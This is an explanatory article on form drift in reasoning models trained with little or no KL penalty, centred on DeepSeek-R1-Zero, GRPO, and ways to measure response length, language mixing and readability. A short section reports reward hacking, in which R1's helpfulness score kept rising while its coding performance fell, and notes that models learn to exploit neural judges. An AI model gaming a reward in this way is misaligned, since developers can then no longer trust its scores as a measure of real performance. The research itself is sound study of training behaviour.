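# Form drift in reasoning models trained with little or no KL penalty: length growth, language mixing and loss of readability

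## Reinforcement learning for reasoning, and what is meant by form

Form drift is a change in how a language model writes that emerges during training without being directly rewarded. The text may grow longer, switch between languages or become hard to follow. It occurs mostly in reasoning models, which write out their working before answering and which developers train largely by rewarding correct answers. The best-known case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reports that the model's mathematics scores rose steeply during training and its responses grew steadily longer, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. DeepSeek built a second model, DeepSeek-R1, largely to fix these problems.

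### From predicting text to rewarding answers

A language model starts as a base model, a neural network trained on trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) to predict each token from the ones before it. The network assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a prompt, and each response is a random sample from this distribution. Reinforcement learning researchers call the distribution a policy. A base model continues text in the style of its training data and does not consistently answer questions. DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base model for both R1-Zero and R1, has 671 billion parameters and was trained mostly on Chinese and English text.

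The usual next stage is supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model to make those responses more probable. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) gives a formula for this stage that weights every token of an example response equally. The model therefore learns the style of the examples as well as their content. Training on a few thousand short English solutions, for instance, will make short English solutions more probable.

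In reinforcement learning, a model learns from responses it generates itself rather than from example responses. Each response receives a numerical score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring responses more probable. For chatbots, the reward has usually come from a second neural network trained on people's preferences. Mathematics and programming allow a simpler, verifiable reward, which a rule computes by comparing the final answer with a known one or by running the program against tests. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards the dominant paradigm for turning language models into reasoning models.

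The reasoning that a model writes before its final answer is its chain of thought. It matters to the result, because each new token depends on all the earlier ones, so an intermediate sum on the page is available to later steps. But the rule that computes the reward looks only at the end. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, put this in symbols. Write $x$ for the prompt, $z$ for the chain of thought and $y$ for the correct answer. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the expected reward on a prompt is the probability that the policy $\pi$ ends at $y$:

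$$\pi(y \mid x) = \sum_z \pi(y \mid x, z)\,\pi(z \mid x)$$

The sum runs over every possible chain of thought, and each chain contributes only through the probability it gives the right answer. A policy that reasons in clear English and gets 80% of problems right therefore gets the same reward as one that reasons in gibberish and gets 80% right. Sullivan and Koller prove that a training run whose reward never falls can end arbitrarily far from human language, while that distance has a finite limit under supervised fine-tuning on a fixed set of examples. The theorem shows that the reward permits drift, but it does not imply that any particular run will drift, and a model that starts out writing ordinary prose could in principle continue to do so.

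Many training recipes include a KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving away from its original style. Developers keep a frozen copy of the model, called the reference policy, and penalise the trained model for departing from it. The penalty is based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is close to zero while the two models give similar probabilities to the same text, and it grows as the trained model comes to favour text that the frozen copy would hardly ever produce. A coefficient, β, sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty applies to every token, including the chain of thought, so it affects form even when the reward does not. Training is unanchored if it has no KL penalty, or if the penalty is too weak or its reference policy is replaced too often to hold the model to its original style. R1-Zero's training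 was unanchored even though it used a KL penalty, because the coefficient was small and DeepSeek kept replacing the reference policy with newer versions of the model.

### One step of GRPO

DeepSeek trained both models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which evaluates each response by comparing it with other responses to the same question. Each step of R1-Zero's training used thirty-two questions, with sixteen responses to each. Four responses to one question are enough to show the arithmetic.

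Suppose the question is 17 × 24, with the known answer 408. The model samples four responses, and the rule gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

| Response | Reward | Reward minus group mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, in English, ends at 408 | 1 | +0.5 | +1 |
| Long, changes to Chinese halfway, ends at 408 | 1 | +0.5 | +1 |
| Short, in English, ends at 398 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
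| Tidy and well explained, with a slip in the last line, ends at 418 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |

The group mean is 0.5. Subtracting it leaves two responses half a point above the average and two half a point below. GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation, the square root of the average squared distance from the mean, which here is also 0.5. The result is the advantage of each response: +1, +1, −1, −1. (Wang and colleagues define the standard deviation by dividing by the number of responses. Software that divides by one fewer would give about 0.87 in place of 1.)

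The last part of the step updates the model, raising the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowering the probability of those with a negative one. A clipping rule removes the incentive to move any probability too far in one update. If only one of the four answers had been right, its advantage would have been about +1.73 and the others' about −0.58, so a rare success is reinforced more strongly. If all four are right, or all four wrong, every advantage is zero and the reward contributes nothing to the update.

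GRPO computes one advantage for the whole response and applies it to every token in it. In the table, every token in the second response gets +1, including the Chinese words, and every token in the fourth gets −1, including the clear explanations. (The original GRPO loss also divides each response's contribution by its length, which has separate effects.) Over many questions, a stylistic habit unrelated to correctness should be reinforced about as much as it is discouraged, so the reward by itself gives it no steady direction and it can drift. A habit that happens to accompany correct answers will become more common, whether or not it helped to produce them.

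### What R1-Zero's reward checked

DeepSeek applied GRPO directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, without supervised fine-tuning first. Its researchers suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover, and they wanted to see how it developed without them. They put each question in a short English template that describes a conversation in which a user asks a question and an assistant first reasons inside "think" tags, then answers inside "answer" tags. The template contains no guidance on how to reason.

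DeepSeek-AI gave equal weight to two rewards and added them together, one for a correct result and one for format. In mathematics, the model had to put its final answer in a fixed place, such as a box, so that a rule could compare it with the reference answer and return an accuracy reward of 1 or 0. For accuracy in other domains, a compiler and a set of test cases checked competitive programming solutions, and a rule compared answers to multiple-choice science questions with the correct option. The format reward depended on whether the reasoning was inside its tags.

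Neither part of the reward depended on the words between the think tags. A chain of thought of 50 tokens earned as much as one of 20,000 if both led to the right answer in the right place. All the questions were in Chinese or English, but the reward did not check whether the reasoning was in the same language as the question or whether a person could follow it. The only limit on length was a technical cap on each response, set at 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 training steps and 65,536 after that. A response that reached the cap before giving an answer would presumably have earned nothing for accuracy.

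Even the format reward must have lost its influence fairly early. Once every response in a group uses the tags correctly, each gets the same format reward. This raises the group mean by the same amount, so subtracting the mean cancels it, and the advantages then depend only on the answers.

DeepSeek chose not to add a neural network to judge the quality of the reasoning. DeepSeek-AI says that models learn to exploit such judges during large-scale training, and that retraining the judge takes computing power and complicates the process. Without the judge, the training signal remained a reliable measure of correctness, but only the weak KL penalty constrained the form of the reasoning. DeepSeek-R1's training added more control over form, with readable examples before reinforcement learning and a reward for keeping to one language.

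### Form drift as a concept

The idea is older than reasoning models. Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, separated learning "what" to say from learning "how" to say it. One program described a picture so that a second could pick it out from a pair, and both earned a reward when the choice was right. When they started from a captioning model that already wrote English, training on this reward alone eroded the model's core knowledge of the language. They called this language drift, and added a KL term that tied the model to its original version. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019) had already reported the same problem in a translation game, where unconstrained training on reward made word use flatter and more repetitive. Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*,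 described dialogue agents that slowly lost both grammar and meaning as they got better at their task.

In those games, a listener had to be able to use the message. A reasoning model's chain of thought lacks even that constraint, because only the model itself uses it.

Form drift is similar to language drift but not identical. Sullivan and Koller define language drift as distance from human language, which they measure as the KL divergence between the distribution of human text and that of the model. They are unsure how to treat language mixing, since bilingual people often mix languages. Form drift is a change from the model's own earlier writing that the reward did not require. If a model wrote its reasoning in one language before training and in two afterwards, and no reward required the second, its form has drifted, even if the mixture sounds natural to a bilingual reader.

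The choice of definition affects how much one can conclude. Sullivan and Koller also prove that any cap on language drift caps the reward a model can reach, but the theorem leaves open whether readable reasoning must lower accuracy, which experiments have to settle. In the proof, the ideal policy puts all its probability on the single best answer, which places it infinitely far from a human distribution that gives every answer some chance. All of that distance can come from the answers, with the reasoning unchanged. Sullivan and Koller concede this, but reply that on problems people get wrong, human-style reasoning followed by a right answer would mean that the words had changed their meaning. A critic could reasonably object that a correct argument in plain English may be rare among people but is still plain English.

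### Reward hacking and useful change

Two other things look like form drift. One is reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the reward to score well without doing what its developers wanted. DeepSeek-AI documents a case from the later training of R1, where a neural network scored responses for helpfulness. The scoring was flawed and rewarded odd behaviour, so the score kept rising while performance on programming problems fell.

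R1-Zero's language mixing differs from reward hacking because its mathematical answers were correct and deserved the reward. There is some case for calling drift a form of hacking, since DeepSeek also wanted readable reasoning and a reward that ignores readability is arguably flawed, but the two need different repairs. A developer stops hacking by fixing the check that the model exploits. With drift there may be no faulty check to fix, and the developer has to add something missing, such as an anchor, a set of examples or a further term in the reward.

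Useful change can also be mistaken for form drift. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over training while its average response kept getting longer. Some of the added text was clearly reasoning. DeepSeek-AI counted words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" and found five to seven times as many as at the start, in passages where the model checked a step or tried another approach. The shared rise in accuracy and length does not prove that one caused the other, since more training could have increased both. Both also jumped at step 8,200, when DeepSeek-AI doubled the maximum response length, which is somewhat better evidence that allowing longer responses helped.

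The extra length was not an explicit goal of training, and more of it is not always better. In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) studied the finished R1 on mathematics and found that each problem has a "sweet spot", a range of reasoning lengths with the highest accuracy, beyond which accuracy drops substantially. They also found that R1 often goes back over approaches it has already examined, which they call rumination, and that a token limit could reduce computation considerably with little loss of accuracy.

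A single observed change can be partly drift and partly useful. Suppose a model's average response grows from 1,000 to 5,000 tokens during training, and cutting it to 3,000 loses no correct answers but cutting it further does. About half of the growth was useful and the other half was drift, although the curve of average length shows only one smooth rise. Language mixing and unreadable shorthand are also hard to classify, because text that a person cannot follow may still help the model reach the answer.

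## Measuring length, language and readability during training

Measuring form drift requires a record of how the model wrote before training. The simplest method is to set aside a fixed list of questions and run the model on them before training and at regular intervals during it, with the same prompt, sampling settings and token limit each time. Logging the responses the model produces for training takes less compute but is less reliable, because the questions change from step to step. *Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao et al., 2026) applied R1-Zero's approach to a model with a trillion parameters and moved to harder questions after 2,800 steps. Responses kept getting longer after the move, but the training responses alone cannot show how much of that growth came from the harder questions and how much from a change in the model.

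Sampling settings also affect these measurements. DeepSeek-AI found that greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, made long reasoning more repetitive and results vary a lot between checkpoints (saved versions of the model), so it evaluated R1 with random sampling instead.

### Length

Most developers plot average response length. Question difficulty, accuracy and the token limit all affect this average, even if the model's style stays the same. The limit cuts off the longest responses, so the average can jump when the limit is raised, as R1-Zero's did at step 8,200.

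In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained ten open base models with GRPO and logged two measures in addition to average response length. The clip ratio is the proportion of responses that hit the length limit, and the average stopped length covers only responses that ended normally. For most of the models, the clip ratio stayed below 5% while the stopped length rose steadily, so the growth was real. Mistral-7B had a high clip ratio and an erratic stopped length. When the researchers read its responses, they found gibberish in a mixture of languages, which could not be seen from the average length alone.

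It also helps to measure correct and incorrect responses separately. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran DeepSeek-V3-Base and R1-Zero on the same 500 competition problems from MATH. They sorted the responses into correct, incorrect, unformatted and truncated, and gave average lengths for all but the truncated ones. They measured length in characters, not tokens.

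| Response | DeepSeek-V3-Base | R1-Zero | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 621.3 | 4,965.4 | 8.0 times |
| Incorrect | 1,038.9 | 8,206.1 | 7.9 times |
| Unformatted | 880.7 | 7,870.3 | 8.9 times |

Average response length can fall even when neither correct nor incorrect responses get shorter. With the lengths in the base model's row, the average would be about 830 characters if half the responses were correct, but about 663 if 90% were.

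Incorrect responses were about 1.67 times as long as correct ones before training and about 1.65 times as long after it. A graph of the lengths would show the gap widening from about 418 characters to 3,241, but both kinds grew by about the same proportion. GRPO's loss contains a length bias that should favour long incorrect responses in particular, so one might take the steady ratio as evidence that the bias had little effect on R1-Zero.

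The ratio cannot support that conclusion, because the correct and incorrect responses come from different questions. Suppose a test has 60 easy questions, which take 1,000 tokens each, and 40 hard ones, which take 3,000, whether the answer is right or wrong. A model that gets half of each right averages 1,800 tokens for both correct and incorrect responses. After training, it gets all the easy questions right and still half the hard ones. Its correct responses now average 1,500 tokens and its incorrect ones 3,000, so the ratio has doubled even though no response has changed length.

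Something similar probably happened with R1-Zero. Liu and colleagues report that training corrected most of the base model's wrong answers, so the remaining errors presumably came from harder questions, which should have raised the ratio. It may have stayed level because the table leaves out truncated responses. These are the longest responses, so if most of them would have ended in a wrong answer, the figure for incorrect responses is too low. The table is good evidence that R1-Zero wrote about eight times as much even when it was right, but weak evidence about whether errors made responses longer.

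A better test compares correct and incorrect responses to the same question, but it requires many samples per question and works only on questions the model gets right some of the time. Another option is to compare models only on questions they all answered correctly. Tang and colleagues did this with their model and four others on competition problems, and found that theirs used 6,368 tokens on average, less than half as many as any of the others. The same method works for successive checkpoints of one model. If responses get much longer on questions that the untrained model already answered correctly, the extra text is unlikely to have been necessary. These questions are mostly easy, however, so the method doesn't show what happens on hard ones.

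None of these numbers measures quality. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) trained three small models with length penalties of different strengths and found that accuracy often peaked at an intermediate length. One model scored 24.7% on AIME 2024 with responses of about 6,600 tokens, but 19.5% without a penalty, when its responses averaged over 12,000 tokens. As responses got longer, the most common answer across repeated samples was correct more often, but individual answers varied more. The best length could therefore be longer for a majority vote over many samples than for a single response.

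### Language

Language mixing is harder to count than it looks, because the result depends on the unit. *DeepSeek-R1* uses words: the number of words in the target language divided by the number of words in the chain of thought. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) uses lines. A small classifier called fastText labels each line with a language, and the paper then calculates the entropy of the shares $p_i$ of the different languages:

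$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

The base of the logarithm only sets the scale. With base 2, text in one language scores 0, and text that is 50% English, 30% Chinese and 20% French scores about 1.49. But a response written entirely in the wrong language also scores 0. Averaging the shares over a whole dataset before computing the score can also mislead, because if half the responses are entirely in English and half entirely in Chinese, the score is 1 although no response mixes the two.

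Language mixing can also be measured by sentence. *Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling* (2025) examined how s1, a model fine-tuned on English reasoning, responded to questions in four languages. At least 92.5% of its sentences were purely English. In most of the rest, s1 quoted a phrase from the question and then reasoned about it in English. A program counts these sentences as mixed, although a person working on a foreign text would also quote phrases this way.

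Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, counted the points where the text switches between Chinese and English. They also measured the average number of tokens between switches and the fraction of tokens not in the language of the question.

Mathematical text upsets all these measures. Take a short passage of the kind a model might write in reply to a Chinese question:

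> 当 x = 0 时，除法会 undefined。由 Cauchy 不等式，AB ≤ 5。用 print(n) 检查。

In English this is "When x = 0, the division is undefined. By the Cauchy inequality, AB ≤ 5. Check with print(n)." A Chinese mathematician would probably object only to the word "undefined". A program that treats every run of Latin letters as English reaches a very different result, which improves as it learns to ignore more:

| What the program ignores | Words in Chinese | Switches |
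|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 of 14 (57%) | 10 |
| Single letters and "AB" | 8 of 11 (73%) | 6 |
| The code as well | 8 of 10 (80%) | 4 |
| The name "Cauchy" as well | 8 of 9 (89%) | 2 |

Even counting words requires a choice about where each Chinese word ends, because written Chinese has no spaces between words. A sentence classifier would probably label the first sentence Chinese and miss "undefined", and it might label the last one English because it contains more letters of code than Chinese characters.

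Li and colleagues remove formulas, digits, Greek letters, single letters, function names such as "sin", and short runs of capitals such as "AB". They then tell the languages apart by character set, which works for Chinese and English but would fail for English and French. If the formulas were left in, the response to an English question would look more English than it is, and a short lapse into Chinese would be easy to miss.

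The choice of measure can reverse a comparison. Li and colleagues gave R1-Zero and R1 the 500 MATH questions in Chinese. R1 switched language on 27.1% of the questions and R1-Zero on 10.9%, and R1 averaged 4.39 switches per question, compared with 0.21 for R1-Zero. But 0.82% of R1-Zero's tokens were in the wrong language, compared with 0.38% of R1's. Apparently, R1-Zero switched rarely and stayed in the other language longer, while R1 inserted occasional English words. DeepSeek-AI had described R1-Zero as the model with the mixing problem. Li and colleagues suggest that they may have found fewer switches in it because they used greedy decoding.

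Li and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3-Base switched language on 32.2% of the Chinese questions, nearly ten times per question on average. By these figures, the training that produced R1-Zero reduced language mixing, but they disregard the result because the base model often rambled about irrelevant things and failed to stop. Because a base model can be a misleading baseline, a second one is worth keeping from early in training, once the model reliably answers the question and ends its response.

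Longer responses have more room for language switches, so the count may rise only because responses are getting longer. Dividing by the number of tokens corrects for this. When Li and colleagues did so for Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview, longer responses still had slightly more switches per token.

### Readability

Readability is how easily a person can follow the text, and no automatic measure captures it well. The check that needs the least compute measures repetition, for example as the share of ten-word sequences in a response that have already appeared in it. This catches a model stuck in a loop, but it also penalises ordinary algebra, which repeats the same expressions from line to line, and misses a model that keeps making the same point in new words. Loops often run until the token limit, so this check should include the truncated responses that a length average leaves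 out.

Formatting rules also take little compute, so they can run on every response. When DeepSeek-AI collected reasoning examples for R1 from an intermediate model, it discarded those with mixed languages, long paragraphs or code blocks, because the output was sometimes chaotic and hard to read. But such rules check formatting, not clarity, so they can pass private shorthand in short paragraphs and reject a clear proof written as one long paragraph. The share of responses with a correctly formatted answer is also a poor guide to readability. Liu and colleagues found more unformatted responses from R1-Zero than from its base model, which shows a failure to follow the template but doesn't show whether the reasoning was clear.

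Human rating comes closest to the definition, but its main problem is the time it takes. R1-Zero's training generated 8,192 responses at a time, often thousands of tokens long, so people can read only a tiny sample. Raters also differ in what they can follow. Someone who reads both Chinese and English may hardly notice a switch that stops another reader completely, and someone who knows the mathematics can fill in missing steps. Using the same raters throughout, without telling them which checkpoint produced which text, at least keeps these differences from looking like drift.

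A language model can do the rating instead. Tang and colleagues gave a judge model two chains of thought for the same problem and asked it to choose the one with stronger logic, clearer expression and fewer flaws. Over 90 AIME problems, the judge preferred their model's reasoning to that of each of four competitors by a wide margin. They conclude that people find its reasoning easier to follow, but the evidence doesn't show this, because the judge was a language model and may have no difficulty with mixed languages or compressed notation that a human reader couldn't follow. The judge's instructions also combined clarity with correctness, so a model could win by making fewer mistakes.

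Judges can also favour whichever response comes first, or the longer one. DeepSeek-AI took precautions against both biases when it used DeepSeek-V3 to compare responses for training a model to score helpfulness. It collected four judgements per pair with the order randomised, averaged them, and kept preferred and rejected responses comparable in length across the dataset. A developer tracking drift could do the same when comparing later checkpoints with a fixed early baseline, and check a sample of the verdicts against human raters.

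Tang and colleagues also tested whether other models could learn from the reasoning by fine-tuning two smaller models on 100,000 of their model's chains of thought. The two models scored 5.8 and 4.5 points higher than versions trained on 800,000 examples from R1. This test measures how well a chain of thought teaches another model, and a stronger teacher could produce the same result without writing more readably.

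### Counting reflection

Developers often count words that suggest a model is checking its own work, to see what the extra length contains. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek-AI counted ten words that three experts chose: "wait", "mistake", "however", "but", "retry", "error", "verify", "wrong", "evaluate" and "check". The count rose five- to sevenfold. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000.

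DeepSeek-AI interprets this as the model learning different forms of reflection at different stages. The evidence is weaker than it seems, because a response several times longer will contain several times as many common words like "but" at the same rate of use. If the figure is a raw count, a five- to sevenfold rise could even mean that reflective words became less frequent per line, since correct responses to the MATH questions grew eightfold in length. The spike in "wait" is also hard to interpret because it roughly coincided with the increase in the token limit.

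Zeng and colleagues argue that such keywords correlate only weakly with actual reflection. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to label four kinds of behaviour, including verification and backtracking. In Mistral-Small-24B, verification and backtracking rose from almost nothing to about half of all responses. In most of the Qwen2.5 models, responses grew longer without a comparable rise in reflection. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025) instead reports an "average correct reflection length" alongside average response length. The reflection figure was higher throughout training, and both began to rise faster at around step 680. This does not show that reflection caused the growth, since longer responses have more chances to include reflection.

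Liu and colleagues combined keywords with a model's judgement to detect reflection, because each method produced its own false positives. They left "wait" off their keyword list because it was too often misleading. "Check again" could also mislead, as in one response that used it only as an instruction to try the next value of $k$. Their judge, GPT-4o-mini, labelled another response reflective when it had only stepped from one multiple of 4 down to the next. Using each method to filter the other removes many of these errors but may also exclude reflection that contains none of the listed phrases.

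This combined method detected a fair amount of self-reflection in DeepSeek-V3-Base, before any reinforcement learning. Some of its responses included "Aha" and "wait". R1-Zero reflected more often, so training seems to have amplified behavior the base model already had.

Liu and colleagues then tested whether reflection went with better answers. They took the questions on which R1-Zero had reflected at least once in eight attempts, sampled 100 responses to each, and compared the accuracy of responses with and without reflection. For nearly half of the questions, the reflective responses were no more accurate. Comparing responses to the same question removes the effect of difficulty, so this is stronger evidence than a correlation across the whole test. Reflection could still be useful, though. A model may reflect because it has already run into trouble, so those responses could have done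 worse without it, and there is little room for improvement on questions that R1-Zero almost always gets right. Liu and colleagues also say that reflection may have helped during training by leading the model to try more approaches.

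## What a KL penalty does to the form of outputs

A reward for correct answers does not specify how the reasoning is worded, and in many training recipes the KL penalty is the only term that acts on the wording. In theory, even a tiny penalty preserves much of the original style, but a penalty as small as R1-Zero's is easily overwhelmed in practice.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

Write $o$ for a whole response, including the chain of thought, and $R(o)$ for its reward. For each prompt, training with a KL penalty tries to maximise

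$$J(\pi) = \sum_o \pi(o)\,R(o) \;-\; \beta \sum_o \pi(o)\,\log\frac{\pi(o)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(o)}$$

The first sum is the expected reward and the second is the KL divergence from the reference policy. To find the best policy, treat each probability $\pi(o)$ as a number that can move freely, as long as they all add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) works through the calculation with a Lagrange multiplier λ, which enforces that condition. Differentiating with respect to $\pi(o)$ and setting the result to zero gives

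$$R(o) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(o)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(o)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0$$

and solving for $\pi(o)$ gives

$$\pi^*(o) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\rm ref}(o)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R(o)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $Z$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the only maximum, as *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) notes, and physicists know it as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution. For form, the interesting quantity is the ratio between two responses $a$ and $b$:

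$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\rm ref}(a)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(b)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R(a)-R(b)}{\beta}\right)$$

If the two responses earn the same reward, the exponential equals 1 and the odds between them are the same as in the reference policy. A verifiable reward gives every correct answer the same score, so the best policy keeps the reference policy's odds among correct answers.

Suppose a reference policy writes in English 90% of the time and mixes languages the other 10%, and that its English responses are right 30% of the time and its mixed ones 45%. Correct English responses then make up 27% of its output and correct mixed ones 4.5%, a ratio of 6 to 1. The optimal policy keeps that ratio for any β above zero. With β = 1, it is right 56% of the time and mixes languages in 11.5% of its responses. With β = 0.1 or less, it is almost always right and mixes languages in 14.3%. Some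 extra mixing is therefore consistent with a perfectly enforced penalty, because the reference policy's mixed responses were right more often, but the share cannot exceed one in seven.

When β = 0, the second sum vanishes and every mixture of correct responses is equally good. The form of the trained model's outputs then depends on the path that training took.

A β of 0.001 fixes the odds only very weakly, while a β of 0 leaves them completely open. *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) rewrites the objective as a constant minus β times the KL divergence between the current policy and the best one. In the example, a policy that gave only correct, mixed-language answers would have a divergence of log 7, or about 1.95, from the best policy. At β = 0.001, that divergence lowers the objective by about 0.002, which is the value of one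 right answer in 500. Mixing languages would therefore raise the objective if it improved accuracy by more than that.

For the reference's odds between two responses to be preserved, their rewards also have to be exactly equal. At β = 0.001, a response that scores 0.01 more than another has its odds multiplied by $e^{10}$, about 22,000. Even preserved odds can be very lopsided, since small differences in the probability of each token multiply over a long response, so a KL penalty that preserves the reference's habits may not preserve variety. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows that with weak regularisation and equal verifiable rewards, the optimal distribution itself tends to concentrate.

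### Why real training can end somewhere else

All this applies to a policy that has reached its optimum and can set the probability of every response separately. A neural network midway through training meets neither condition. Its language can often shift long before it has learned to avoid its mistakes.

If the model in the example could change only how often it used each form, with accuracy fixed at 30% for English and 45% for mixed language, the average rewards of the two forms would differ by 0.15. The same calculation then gives optimal odds of mixed language to English of $\tfrac{1}{9}\exp(0.15/\beta)$.

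| β | Share of mixed responses if the policy can change everything | Share if it can change only its language |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.5% | 11.4% |
| 0.1 | 14.3% | 33% |
| 0.05 | 14.3% | 69% |
| 0.01 | 14.3% | over 99.9% |

A real model is between the two columns, and probably closer to the right-hand one early in training. If it later learned to be right just as often in English, a small penalty would pull it back towards the original odds very slowly, and without a penalty nothing would pull it back.

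Training can also move the other way, toward English. This happens in a program that keeps a separate score for each of the four kinds of response (English or mixed, right or wrong) and converts the scores into probabilities with softmax. Plain gradient ascent with β = 0 changes each score by that response's probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. Correct English starts six times as common as correct mixed language, so its score rises six times as fast and its lead grows. The reward and the starting model's behaviour are the same in both cases. The result depends on how an update to one response affects the others, which the reward alone does not determine.

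*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that training on expected reward inherently tends to collapse onto a few of the equally good outcomes, and that a KL penalty only counters this tendency and needs careful tuning to prevent collapse. If so, a model trained without a KL penalty shouldn't be expected to keep its original mix of styles just because the reward favors none of them.

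Sullivan and Koller conclude that each reinforcement learning run drifted in its own direction, and they have some evidence for this. They trained three small base models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, with five random seeds for each method. They cut each model's chains of thought short and had the other four models of the same kind guess the final answer. Llama and Gemma models trained by reinforcement learning were worse at following one another's chains than those trained on worked examples. Qwen, which mainly needed to learn to stop after answering, showed the opposite. The conclusion is reasonable, but unrelated models also had more trouble following the Llama and Gemma chains, so those chains may simply have been less clear to any reader. The experiment did not compare different values of β.

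### In the reward or in the loss

Training code can apply a KL penalty to the reward or to the loss, and the choice affects output length. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older algorithm that GRPO simplifies, usually subtracts the penalty from the reward at every token. GRPO adds it to the loss instead.

In the PPO version, the KL penalty accumulates over the tokens of a response. Suppose the trained policy diverges from the reference by 0.05 nats per token, which means it gives its own tokens about 5% more probability than the reference does, on average. (A nat is the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms.) With β = 0.001, a response of 1,000 tokens loses 0.05 of reward. One of 10,000 tokens loses 0.5, half the reward for a right answer, and at 20,000 tokens the penalty cancels that reward completely. *DeepSeek-R1* gives this as a difference between the algorithms, noting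 that PPO penalises cumulative divergence, which may implicitly penalise length and stop responses from growing.

The reason GRPO differs lies in which tokens bear the cost. PPO's update for a token takes account of everything that follows it, including later penalties. If a model writes "wait" and then spends 3,000 tokens checking its work, the divergence in those 3,000 tokens counts against the "wait". In GRPO, the advantage contains only the reward, and the penalty on each token depends on the divergence at that token alone. The 3,000 tokens add nothing to the cost of the word that led to them. If the loss also averages over tokens, a response of 10,000 tokens at 0.05 nats each incurs the same total penalty as one of 1,000. (The 6-to-1 odds above assume that early choices bear their later costs, as in PPO, so GRPO's optimum would be somewhat different.)

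The arithmetic in DeepSeek's explanation is sound, but its published comparison of the two algorithms doesn't test the explanation. DeepSeek trained a 16-billion-parameter coding model and plotted its accuracy on MATH, but gave no figures for output length.

PPO's KL penalty isn't really a length penalty either. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) proves that a KL penalty summed over the reasoning grows at least in proportion to length if the policy departs from the reference at a constant fraction of positions. Long stretches of text that the reference would likely have generated anyway add almost nothing to the penalty.

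GRPO's penalty never pushes a token's log-probability down with a strength greater than β, however improbable the token is under the reference model. The penalty estimates the divergence as $r - \log r - 1$, where $r$ is the reference's probability divided by the policy's. If the policy gives a token a probability of 50% and the reference gives it 0.5%, $r$ is 0.01 and the estimate is about 3.6 nats. But training uses the slope of this estimate, which pushes the token's log-probability down with a strength of only β(1 − $r$), or 0.99β in this example. The reward pushes the same token up or down with a strength equal to the advantage, which is typically around 1. At β = 0.001, one correct answer that happens to contain the token therefore raises its log-probability about as much as a thousand such penalty updates lower it.

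When a habit is unrelated to correctness, the reward's pushes on it largely cancel, while the KL penalty always pushes toward the reference model. A small penalty coefficient β could therefore restrain a habit that is drifting at random. It is unlikely to restrain one that appears even slightly more often in right answers than in wrong ones.

### What closeness to a reference preserves

The KL penalty is the difference between two terms. One rewards text that is probable under the reference model, and the other rewards the policy for remaining unpredictable. Researchers have tried using only the first term, with mixed results.

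*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) added a bonus for correct responses that were likely under the reference policy. The average response grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens and became repetitive, with only 17.7% of its two-token sequences distinct, compared with 71.3% before training. Repetitive text is easy to predict, so it earned the bonus. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* found a similar problem in its translation game. Rewarding likelihood under a language model reduced drift somewhat, but the output overused common grammatical words and did not preserve the meaning.

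The second term can also make outputs worse. When Lu and colleagues tried a full KL penalty on their dialogue agents, it did worse than no penalty on both the task and the language score, which they attributed to the term that encourages unpredictability. Removing that term improved both scores. Their models were much smaller than today's, and the conflicting results probably reflect different tasks and training methods. Still, the results show that staying close to a model of good text doesn't guarantee good text, so tracking KL divergence during training can't replace measuring length, language and readability directly.

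### R1-Zero's moving reference

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps with a KL coefficient of 0.001. Every 400 steps it replaced the reference policy with the latest version of the model, so training used 26 references. DeepSeek says it did this because the policy can move far from its starting point over thousands of steps, and updating the reference balances exploration against stability.

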